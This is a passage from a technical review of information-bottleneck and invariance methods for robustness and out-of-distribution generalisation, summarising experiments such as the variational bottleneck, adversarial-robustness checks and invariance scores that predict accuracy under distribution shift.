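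Achille and Soatto tried to examine natural nuisances without naming them first. They trained networks to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as hair colour and expression, and then trained a second network to generate a face from the representation. With a small penalty on the information in the weights, the generated faces kept the original background. With a larger penalty, they kept the attributes but had a new background and hairstyle. The pictures show some of what the representation has lost, but they do not measure the loss in bits. The representation may also still contain details that the second network fails to reproduce.

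## Experiments that penalise information during training

Achille and Soatto's penalty reduced the nuisance information in a network's representation. The experiments in this section test whether lowering an information measure in this way raises accuracy under shift. Nobody can compute the measures exactly for a network trained on photographs, so researchers train with substitutes, and a gain in accuracy may come from some other effect of the substitute rather than from lowering the measure.

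### A bound that makes the bottleneck trainable

Neither term in the bottleneck objective H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) can be computed directly for a large network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each with an upper bound that can be estimated from a batch of examples.

The bound on the label term is the classifier's own log loss, which is never below H(Y|Z). For the other term, the encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every unit, then draws the unit's value from that normal distribution. Alemi and colleagues compare the result with a fixed reference distribution r(z), a standard normal. For any choice of r,

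I(Z;X) = average of D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) − D(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves an upper bound on I(Z;X). The training loss is then the average of

−log q(y|z) + β D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

Gradients can pass through the random draw because z is computed as μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise that does not depend on the weights.

For a single unit whose output has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. It is zero if the unit outputs standard normal noise for every image, and it grows as the mean moves away from zero or the standard deviation falls below 1. Suppose the mean is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The unit then carries 1 bit, but the penalty is 3.3 bits. Raising the standard deviation to 0.3 cuts the penalty to 1.8 bits, although the unit still carries almost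 1 bit. Training can therefore lower the penalty substantially while discarding hardly any information.

An upper bound on I(Z;X), which critics cannot provide, is available here because the designers chose the noise and know its distribution. On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained such an encoder on top of the representation from a pre-trained network. With β = 0.01, it kept about 45 bits per image and classified 80.12% of validation images correctly. With β = 0, it kept over 10,000 bits and scored 78.87%, and a version without noise scored 78.75%. The unmodified pre-trained network scored 80.4%, so the penalty only recovered accuracy that the extra layers had lost. The 1,000 labels need at most 10 bits, so the surplus under this bound is at least 35 bits, which is too large for Achille and Soatto's inequality to rule out much.

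On handwritten digits, the network trained with the information penalty had a test error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without it and 1.34% with dropout. Two simpler methods that discourage overconfident predictions, label smoothing and a confidence penalty, gave 1.40% and 1.36% in the same experiments, but 1.23% and 1.17% when their proponents tuned them. These are all in-distribution errors, and the information penalty's advantage over a well-tuned confidence penalty is only 0.04 percentage points.

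### Attacks and corruptions

Most early claims of robustness concern adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image slightly to make a classifier fail. A fast gradient sign attack takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The limit may apply to the largest change to any pixel (an L∞ attack) or to the Euclidean size of the whole change (an L2 attack).

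Alemi and colleagues used a strong L2 attack on 1,000 digits. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary and dropout networks but stayed well above 0% for bottleneck networks over a broad range of β. On ImageNet, they tried to make the classifier label 30 images as soccer balls. They succeeded with all 30 against the ordinary networks but with only 17 against the bottleneck network, and needed changes about seven times as large as for the noise-free version. The bottleneck network still misclassified all 30 images.

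In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi tested the conditional entropy bottleneck on larger networks. They added standard normal noise to the last hidden layer's output f(x) during training, but not at test time, and learned a mean μ_y for each class. The penalty is the average of ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² nats over images, multiplied by an adjustable weight. It pulls each image's representation towards its class mean.

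They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalty strengths. The eight with the strongest penalties never rose above chance. The others scored 93.9% to 95.1% on clean images, close to the 94.4% of an ordinary network. Under an L2 attack, the most robust exceeded 80%, compared with 66% for the ordinary network and 45.7% for one that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images, the standard defence, known as adversarial training. Many of the bottleneck networks also beat the adversarially trained network on the L∞ attack it had been trained against, where the ordinary network scored 8%.

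On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi chose the penalty weight that gave the best accuracy on clean test images. For a ResNet-50 without data augmentation, the error fell from 24.0% to 22.8% on clean images and from 71.3% to 65.4% on images with added Gaussian noise. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that commonly fool image networks, the error fell from 96.8% to 94.9%. Fischer also tested two CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. The network with the stronger penalty scored 97.5% on the original test set and 93.6% on the new one, compared with 97.1% and 91.9% for the other network.

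The results on adversarial attacks held up much less well than the others. An attack that follows gradients can fail because the loss is nearly flat around an image, even though a small change would fool the classifier, a problem called gradient obfuscation. Fischer argued that this did not explain the results, because the network also resisted attacks computed on other networks. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, applied more direct checks to networks they trained themselves.

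On digits, the attack could change each pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. No classifier should then beat the 10% expected from guessing, yet bottleneck networks did against the one-step attack. Under PGD with a smaller limit, restarting the attack from more random points reduced their accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single PGD run was so unreliable that some ordinary networks outscored an adversarially trained one. Under a combination of stronger attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary networks and 15.8% for the best conditional-bottleneck network, and results varied widely between random starting points.

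Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck networks, and that it is unclear whether any advantage remains. They used a smaller network than Fischer and Alemi, so they did not retest the same models. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) reports that a later variant passes several checks for obfuscation, such as whether a one-step attack does less damage than PGD. Its listed checks do not include repeated restarts, which exposed the weakness of the earlier models. Obfuscation cannot explain the gains on noisy images or new test sets, which do not depend on the network's gradients, but those gains are only a few percentage points.

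### Rewarding information that survives a change

Two other methods are based on the idea that a robust representation should keep label information after the input changes, so they combine a penalty with a reward for keeping that information.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, let an attacker move every input by a limited amount and record the lowest information that the representation can then carry about the altered input. Call this I_min. If there are K equally common classes, Fano's inequality shows that every classifier on the representation has an error rate under attack of at least

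1 − (I_min + 1) / log₂ K

with I_min in bits. For an adversarially trained network with an estimated I_min of 1.56 bits on CIFAR-10, the formula caps accuracy under attack at 77%. For ordinary networks, whose estimates were close to zero, the cap is about 30%. The measured accuracies were around 50% and close to zero.

These caps on accuracy depend on underestimating the information, which Zhu and colleagues estimated by applying MINE to the class scores. An estimate that is too low makes the cap too strict. If 10,000 altered images all received different scores, the exact information would be 13.3 bits, and the theorem would allow perfect accuracy. The estimates may still be useful for ranking networks, because those with a smaller estimated loss of information under attack also tended to lose less accuracy.

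Zhu and colleagues train the encoder without labels, alternating between altering images to lower the estimate and updating the encoder to raise it. They then fit a small classifier to the encoder's output.

| Encoder | Classifier training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises ordinary information | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Maximises ordinary information | Adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% |
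| Maximises worst-case information | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Maximises worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Trained with labels | Ordinary | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Trained with labels | Adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% |

The worst-case objective clearly helped, but of the two encoders that were trained without labels, only the one that used this objective was also trained on attacked images. This could account for much of the difference between them.

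Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, worry that a network will settle for a few shortcuts when the image contains other evidence for the label. They give the encoder a second output, Z_n, and maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − I(Z_n;Y) + α I(X;Z,Z_n)

The encoder's two outputs, Z and Z_n, must together allow a decoder to reconstruct the image, while Z_n must carry no information about the label. All the evidence for the label therefore has to go into Z. In practice, one network learns to predict the label from Z_n and the encoder learns to prevent it, while another pair of competing networks keeps Z and Z_n independent.

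The table gives error rates. AugMix and PixMix are data augmentation methods, and PixMix also uses an extra collection of patterns.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.1% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 41.3% |
| Variational bottleneck | 6.0% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 42.2% |
| AugMix | 6.5% | 15.1% | 14.2% | 39.0% |
| PixMix | 5.4% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 32.0% |
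| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 5.0% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 35.8% |

Penalising information alone made little difference and made results slightly worse in two of the four columns. The extended method improved results in all four. On ImageNet, it lowered a small vision transformer's error from 70.3% to 67.1% on artistic renditions and from 80.3% to 77.7% on sketches. The model's clean error stayed at 25.1%, so better in-distribution accuracy does not explain those gains.

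The theory behind the method does not rule out failure when a shortcut is reversed. Jeong and colleagues assume that the changed input carries as much information about the label as the original, and prove that, under further conditions, Z keeps all of that information. Flipping the colour in the shape-and-colour example satisfies their assumption, but the classifier trained on both features still fails after the flip.

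### Adding a bottleneck to invariant risk minimisation

An information bottleneck can select a shortcut because it ignores environments. Invariant risk minimisation uses environments, but *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can fail when the reliable features completely determine the label, as an animal's shape usually does.

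In the simplest example, the label equals a shape bit, and a background bit agrees with it more often than not, at a rate that varies between environments. A linear classifier with weight 1 on shape, weight ½ on background and a threshold of 0.75 classifies every training image correctly. It is therefore optimal in each environment, and invariant risk minimisation does not rule it out, even with more environments of the same kind. If the background feature later takes the value 3, the classifier gives an image with shape 0 a score of 1.5 and misclassifies it.

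An entropy penalty favours the lower-entropy of two equally accurate representations. If shape and background agree 90% of the time, the pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits, whereas shape alone has 1 bit and still gives perfect accuracy. For a deterministic representation, I(X;Z) equals its entropy, so a bottleneck would keep only the shape. But if labels are noisy and the background predicts them better than the shape does, the bottleneck keeps the background, and only the invariance condition can exclude it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with the invariance condition. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) summarises the goal as finding the predictor with the least entropy among those that are accurate and invariant.

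Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the information bottleneck with the invariance condition works for linear classification and linear regression, under different assumptions. For classification, the dependable features must determine the label up to random noise, separate the classes by a gap and stay within their training range. The background features may go outside their training range, but in training they must be a linear function of the dependable features plus bounded noise. Under these conditions, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both fail, while the bottleneck succeeds with or without the invariance condition. For regression where the background adds information about the label, success depends on the invariance condition, which requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success in the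 classification problem if the dependable features can go outside their training range.

In practice, the experiments penalise the variance of the network's output, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy. The first dataset is a version of the coloured digits in which the digit contains all the information about the label.

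| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary + bottleneck | Invariant risk minimisation | Invariant risk minimisation + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, digit determines label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, original version | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wildlife cameras | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO photographs | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Results on the coloured digits follow the theory closely. The bottleneck helps when the digit determines the label. On the original version, it raises the accuracy of ordinary training only to chance, and the invariance condition provides the remaining improvement. On the two photographic datasets, the bottleneck alone did better than the bottleneck combined with the invariance condition. An artificial test with cows, camels and backgrounds also shows that training can fall far short of the exact method.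 The combined method made no errors with three environments, but with six its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone, although the theory favours both.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

A gain over ordinary training means little if the ordinary training was poorly tuned. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed and reran from scratch every combination of its datasets, algorithms and rules for choosing settings. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training did better than all previously published results. No specialised algorithm beat it by a significant margin under equal conditions, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that such an algorithm is impossible.

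Choosing the penalty weight is a particular problem for information penalties. In the original coloured digits dataset, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so choosing the weight by accuracy on held-out training data will favour one that keeps information about colour. Choosing it by accuracy in the test environment would solve this, but a real user has no data from that environment.

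More recent experiments with large pre-trained models have not settled whether enforcing invariance helps. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Forcing the whole encoder to be invariant to image style gave worse results than standard fine-tuning. They suggest that the penalty makes the model forget useful features from pre-training. Their method gives the image encoder a second output that identifies the style, and penalises correlation between that output and the one used for classification. It did about as well as other robust fine-tuning methods on datasets similar to ImageNet and better on less similar ones.

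They also question whether the usual benchmarks still measure performance on unfamiliar data, since CLIP's training images probably include similar pictures. To approximate a model that had not seen such pictures, they trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, drawings and paintings. CLIP's accuracy on clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%. Its average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so the procedure removed more than familiarity with the chosen styles. Even so, the same doubt about benchmarks applies to the results Ruan and colleagues obtained with CLIP on DomainBed.

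The other recent comparisons are also inconclusive. Ordinary training performed best in Reddy and colleagues' tests on tabular data (2025) but not in the MaskGen trials on medical scans (2026). MaskGen, however, does not penalise information.

### When discarding information does harm

A classifier that ignores too much of its input can miss changes that affect the class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) with an invertible network, whose final layer consists of class scores and the remaining information about the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining information from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, and a person would say that the class had changed, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first.

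They attribute this to ordinary log loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the training labels. Their remedy discourages label information in the part of the final layer that the classifier does not use. Jeong and colleagues' penalty on I(Z_n;Y) has the same purpose.

Discarding information can also prevent a model from recognising that an input is unfamiliar. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers that train on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides, and then receive a very different kind of input. They assume that the input consists of class features and domain features that are independent of each other, and that every training image comes from the same domain. They prove that a sufficient representation that minimises the bottleneck objective contains no information about the domain features,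 much as Achille and Soatto had shown for nuisances independent of the label.

The theorem has limited explanatory power because it assumes full compression, which Kalburge and Lengyel's experiments suggest ordinary training need not achieve. It also applies only to information measured on the training distribution. If every training image is a tissue slide, the domain is constant, so no representation can carry information about it, even one that would respond very differently to a chest X-ray.

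Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on 11 datasets. They report the error rate on one group of images, familiar or unfamiliar, when the detector gets 95% of the other group right. Random guessing gives an error rate of 95%. The table shows averages over ten datasets. "Same domain" refers to held-out classes from the same dataset, and "other domains" to unrelated images. All the classifiers are fine-tuned ResNet-50s, and DINOv2 is a general image model trained without labels.

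| Detector | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier's representation | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, classifier's representation | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours in the classifier | 64.3% | 2.5% |

For a classifier of colon tissue, the confidence score had an average error rate of 53.0% over eight outside datasets. The rate was 96.1% for photographs of textures but 3.3% for chest X-rays. (The abstract gives the 53.0% figure for handwritten digits alone, but the detailed results give 38.2% for them.)

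The remedy uses two representations. A frozen DINOv2 model first rejects any image whose distance to its nearest training images exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images fall within. A second detector then uses the classifier's own representation to detect unfamiliar classes. The filter worked poorly on a dataset of rocks, where outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop raised the threshold. Lowering the threshold so that only 98% of training images fell within it reduced the error rate on that dataset from 52.5% to 27.9%.

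These error rates do not prove that the classifiers lost the domain information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(Z;X_d), where X_d stands for the domain features, and that a detector may fail to use information that is present. In their results on kidney tissue, the confidence score had an error rate of 76.6%, while a distance score computed from features of the same network had an error rate of 3.8%. Those features must have contained plenty of information that distinguishes tissue from other images.

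Fine-tuning made the information harder to use. Nearest-neighbour detection on DINOv2 features had an error rate of 0.9% for inputs from other domains before fine-tuning and 25.4% afterwards. For unfamiliar classes from the same domain, the error rate fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. Training for the task therefore made class differences easier to detect and domain differences harder to detect, which fits partial collapse better than the theorem's result of zero information.

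Jeong and colleagues' experiments also support keeping the discarded information somewhere. Using a score based on the predicted label, they distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.90. Adding a score based on Z_n raised this to 0.98, but did not help with faces or with CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10.

### What produced the gains?

The substitutes change several things at once, most obviously by adding noise, and any of these changes could improve robustness. Alemi and colleagues found surprising resistance to attack even as β approached zero, when the information penalty has almost no effect, and attribute it to the classifier's approximately quadratic form. Comparing networks with and without noise does not isolate the effect of the penalty either. In the conditional method the noise has a fixed size, and without a penalty the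 network can make it negligible by making its outputs larger. The penalty prevents this by pulling together its outputs for each class, which someone might try for reasons unrelated to mutual information.

Lower confidence may also explain the improvement under shift. Penalising the variance of the output, as Ahuja and colleagues do, makes predictions less extreme. Suppose a predictor in the shape-and-colour example uses only colour and gives its answer a probability of 90%. After the flip, it is wrong nine times in ten and its log loss is 3.0 bits. If it lowers that probability to 60%, its log loss falls to 1.26 bits, although it still uses only colour and is wrong just as often. Accuracy is therefore better evidence than log loss that a network has dropped a shortcut.

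The penalty can also speed up training. In Ahuja and colleagues' two-bit example, gradient descent eventually finds the right classifier without any bottleneck, but slowly. When the variance penalty has reduced the relative weight on the background to 0.001, the weight under ordinary training is still at least 0.09. Stopping both runs at that point would show a benefit that longer training might also have produced. Architecture also affects the results. Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, from their CIFAR-10 networks. When they left it in, the bottleneck networks rarely scored above 10% on the L∞ attack.

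A failure is just as hard to attribute to the measure. Korshunova and colleagues built a problem with two features. The first ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. The second ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the label 90% of the time. For any β between 0 and 1, the only optimal solution to the exact bottleneck keeps just the sign of the first feature. The classifier they trained with the variational bound used both features, and shifting the second by 1 was enough to make it misclassify inputs.

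## Comparisons across trained models

Other researchers study existing models instead of training networks with a penalty. They score many models for invariance and correlate the scores with accuracy on data from a new distribution. A strong correlation would make the score useful for choosing between models, but it would not show that greater invariance causes greater accuracy, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which may affect both.

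The studies below use several coefficients. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and R² is the share of variance that a fitted line explains. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly.

### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, scored 150 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. 100 of the networks were trained only on ImageNet, 15 were also trained on large unlabelled collections, and 35 were pre-trained on larger datasets. They were tested on eight sets of images: the standard validation set, three newly collected versions of it, and one set each of sketches, artistic renditions, blurred images and photographs that commonly fool networks.

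Deng and colleagues rotated each test image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its colour, and compared the network's output before and after. Let p be the probability the network gives its top class on the original image, and p′ the same for the altered image. *Effective invariance* is

EI = √(p · p′) if the top class is the same for both images, and 0 otherwise

averaged over the test images. It needs no labels, but it does need images from the new distribution.

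An alternative is an information measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs (their average KL divergence from their midpoint). It is zero when the alteration does not change the output, so a useful score of this kind should correlate negatively with accuracy.

The correlation was r = −0.86 on the standard validation set, but −0.17, +0.13 and −0.30 on three sets of shifted images. Effective invariance had correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 on the same four sets.

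The divergence fails because an output can be stable but useless. A network that gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1% for every image has a divergence of zero, the best possible value, but is no more accurate than guessing. Its effective invariance is only 0.001. Deng and colleagues point out that outputs are often flat on difficult images, where the divergence did worst.

Effective invariance avoids this problem by including confidence. A network's average score is the share of images whose top class stays the same after the alteration, multiplied by the network's typical confidence on those images. Confidence is itself a rough estimate of accuracy, and in a well-calibrated network the two are equal on average, so the correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 are not evidence about invariance alone. Confidence does not fully explain them either, because average confidence by itself did not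 correlate strongly with accuracy on the shifted sets. Agreement on the top class, without confidence, correlated more strongly than average confidence but less strongly than effective invariance.

A predictor that relies on a shortcut can still have high effective invariance if it is confident. In the shape-and-colour example, rotating an image changes neither feature. The colour predictor gives its answer a probability of 90% before and after the rotation, so its effective invariance is 0.9 both in training and at test. The shape predictor scores only 0.75, even though it is far more accurate at test. Removing the colour could reveal the shortcut, but someone would first have to suspect that the predictor relies on colour.

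The strength of the correlation also depends on which networks are included. On the blurred images and the photographs chosen to fool networks, 83 of the networks had an accuracy below 20%. Pearson's r was still above 0.88, while the rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. Most networks trained only on ImageNet were scattered at low accuracy, and the linear trend came from those trained on more data. Part of the linear correlation therefore reflects a difference between the two groups, so it is less useful for choosing among the weaker networks.

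Deng and colleagues also evaluated each of six networks on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. For every network, accuracy and effective invariance had a correlation above 0.9 across these test sets. A drop in effective invariance on incoming images could therefore indicate that accuracy has fallen. Deng and colleagues caution that networks designed to be invariant to rotation may not show this correlation.

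### Neighbourhood invariance

How often a model's predictions agree across altered versions of an input can predict accuracy well, even without using the model's confidence, if the alterations are well chosen. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) generated ten altered versions of each test input and recorded the share that the model assigned to the most common predicted class. Later work calls this score *neighbourhood invariance*. They evaluated 3,222 image and text classifiers on over 100 pairs of training and test domains.

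The main competing method was average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labelled data from the training distribution to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new inputs above the same threshold. The table gives the results for image classifiers. The last column compares models that share a training domain and a test domain.

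| Score | R² | Mean error in predicted accuracy (points) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood invariance, varied image changes | 0.892 | 3.97 | 0.750 |
| Neighbourhood invariance, erased patches | 0.303 | 5.97 | 0.205 |
| Neighbourhood invariance, flips and crops | 0.361 | 6.03 | 0.202 |
| ATC, better of two versions | 0.629 | 4.38 | 0.542 |

The first two numerical columns give neighbourhood invariance an unfair advantage over ATC, because it uses test-set labels and ATC does not. Ng and colleagues turned the invariance score into a predicted accuracy by fitting a line to the known accuracies of other models on the same test set. The rank correlations don't depend on this fit, and the best version of neighbourhood invariance is still well ahead of ATC on them. But the versions with erased patches, or with flips and crops, did much worse than ATC, so the result depends on the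 choice of alteration.

Text classifiers gave similar results, with some exceptions. For RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned to predict the star ratings of product reviews, R² was 0.972 with the best method of rewriting the text, 0.967 with random word replacement, and 0.863 with ATC. However, when models of different architectures were ranked together, ATC had the higher τ, 0.67 against 0.59.

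The choice of alteration mattered more on unfamiliar text. Ng and colleagues took classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on clinical notes, a kind of text absent from their training data. For RoBERTa, τ was 0.54 with the best alteration and 0.01 with random word replacement. For small convolutional networks trained from scratch, no alteration gave a τ above 0.25.

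The way Ng and colleagues built their collection of models may have strengthened the correlations. They needed models that differed widely in accuracy, and in most experiments they could get them only by training some on partly random labels. They say this noise makes a model less stable under small changes to the input. Noisy labels can therefore lower both the score and the accuracy, so the correlation might be weaker among models that someone would consider using.

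### Accuracy on familiar data as a confound

In most collections of models, those with higher accuracy in distribution also have higher accuracy out of distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the two accuracies for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted both on a scale that stretches the ends, so that the step from 98% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

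| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected version (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Newly collected version (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

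Models were usually less accurate on new data, but the drop was predictable. For CIFAR-10, models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data when their size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data changed.

Any score that rises with ordinary accuracy will therefore correlate with accuracy after the shift, whether or not it measures robustness. Effective invariance and neighbourhood invariance both rise with ordinary accuracy. To be worth computing, a score has to predict something that a labelled test set from the training distribution does not. *Partial correlation* measures this. For a score s, accuracy a on new data and accuracy f on familiar data, it is

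r(s,a|f) = [r(s,a) − r(s,f) · r(a,f)] / √{[1 − r(s,f)²] · [1 − r(a,f)²]}

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on familiar data, and that accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on new data. The score would then have a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new data even if it added nothing to what accuracy on familiar data already predicts. An observed correlation of 0.91 would correspond to a partial correlation of only 0.23 after controlling for accuracy on familiar data. Deng and colleagues report plain correlations, so their results don't show how much effective invariance adds.

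The linear relation fails in some cases, where an independent measure would be most valuable. Miller and colleagues found weak relations for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, for a different split of the wildlife photographs, and for the tumour benchmark. On the tumour benchmark, networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of network over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation, although strong data augmentation reduced the variation.

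### A score that uses only training-distribution data

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, did control for ordinary accuracy. Their score also needs no images from the new distribution. It compares a model's outputs on two kinds of image pairs:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared distance between outputs for related pairs) / (average squared distance for random pairs)

A related pair is two photographs of the same class or two successive chest X-rays of the same patient. The score approaches 1 if the model gives related images nearly the same output and unrelated images different ones. When random pairs are drawn independently, the score estimates the share of the output's variance that lies between classes.

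The next table covers 27 ImageNet networks. Each partial correlation controls for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

| New data | Spearman's ρ | Partial ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from unusual viewpoints | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Household objects from homes around the world | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| Photographs that commonly fool networks | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| Corrupted images | 0.905 | 0.662 |

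By this test, the score adds a good deal of information beyond accuracy, but it is less clear that this information is about invariance. The score uses the class labels of familiar images to measure how well the network's outputs separate those classes, so it is closely related to accuracy. It may simply be a finer measure of performance on familiar data than a count of right and wrong answers.

Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 chest X-ray models on images from four outside sources. The score's rank correlation with performance on these images averaged 0.715. The correlation for the models' AUROC on X-rays from the original source averaged 0.727 and was higher than the score's for three of the four outside sources. After controlling for that AUROC and the number of parameters, the score had a partial correlation of 0.54 with performance. Someone with labelled X-rays from the original source would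 therefore gain little by replacing AUROC with the score, but might gain by using both.

As with effective invariance, consistency alone was not enough to predict performance. On one of the outside X-ray sets, the distance between outputs for the same patient had a rank correlation of only −0.19 with performance, compared with 0.64 for the distance between random pairs and 0.89 for the full ratio.

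Mahbub and Biswas assume no concept shift. The colour flip violates this assumption, and the score then favours the colour shortcut. The colour predictor scores 0.64 and the shape predictor 0.25 on the training distribution of the shape-and-colour example, with random pairs drawn independently.

### Splitting the error and the domain information

All the scores so far use only a model's outputs. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) instead examined which part of a model's error could be explained by the domain information in its representation. They split the test error into four parts by comparing the trained classifier with others fitted to the same representation. The table applies their split to the shape-and-colour example, for a representation that keeps both features.

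| Classifier | Error measured on | Error | Increase | Name of this part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained one | Training data | 10% | 10 | Training set underfitting |
| Best one for the test data | Test data | 10% | 0 | Test set inseparability |
| Best one for both together | Test data | 25% | 15 | Training–test misalignment |
| The trained one | Test data | 90% | 65 | Classifier non-invariance |

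Someone who knows that colour has flipped can classify the test data from this representation as easily as the training data. Most of the error comes from the classifier, which relies on colour when it could have relied on shape. A single number for the information in the representation would not show this.

Galstyan and colleagues compared seven training methods, including ordinary training, on the tumour benchmark and on digits whose colours identified the digit but differed between environments. They measured domain information by how much better than chance a linear probe could identify the environment, first among the training environments, then with new environments included, and finally within each class. The last two measurements are usable-information versions of marginal and conditional invariance.

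On the coloured digits, every method made the training environments indistinguishable to the probe, but in nearly all cases the probe could still easily recognise the new environment. The error on new environments was usually above 80%. It correlated with the probe's success at 0.4 to 0.5 once new environments were included, so here less domain information did go with better generalisation. One method penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the environment. At a suitable penalty strength, its representation was invariant across all environments, and its error was 9% on both old and new ones.

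The correlation was absent on the tumour benchmark. Even under ordinary training, networks became more invariant to the hospital after the first few epochs. At that point, their representations of data from unseen hospitals often became harder to classify. This inseparability was the largest part of the error for the networks that performed well.

Galstyan and colleagues then tried keeping the domain information. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on top. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in its representation, but the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch in the ordinary way. At the validation hospital, which was also absent from training, the error fell only from 16.4% to 13.8%.

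The comparison shows that a representation can carry plenty of hospital information and still support an accurate classifier. The two networks also differ in architecture and pre-training, so the comparison does not establish that keeping the information caused the improvement, and Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear. Accuracy at this test hospital also varies widely between training runs.

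Domain information is most harmful when it helps the classifier predict the label in the training data. In the experiments described at the beginning, the researchers made the hospital predict the diagnosis in the training data, and pathology encoders with less hospital information lost less performance. The tumour benchmark balances its classes, so the hospital is not itself a shortcut, and the result here does not contradict the earlier one.

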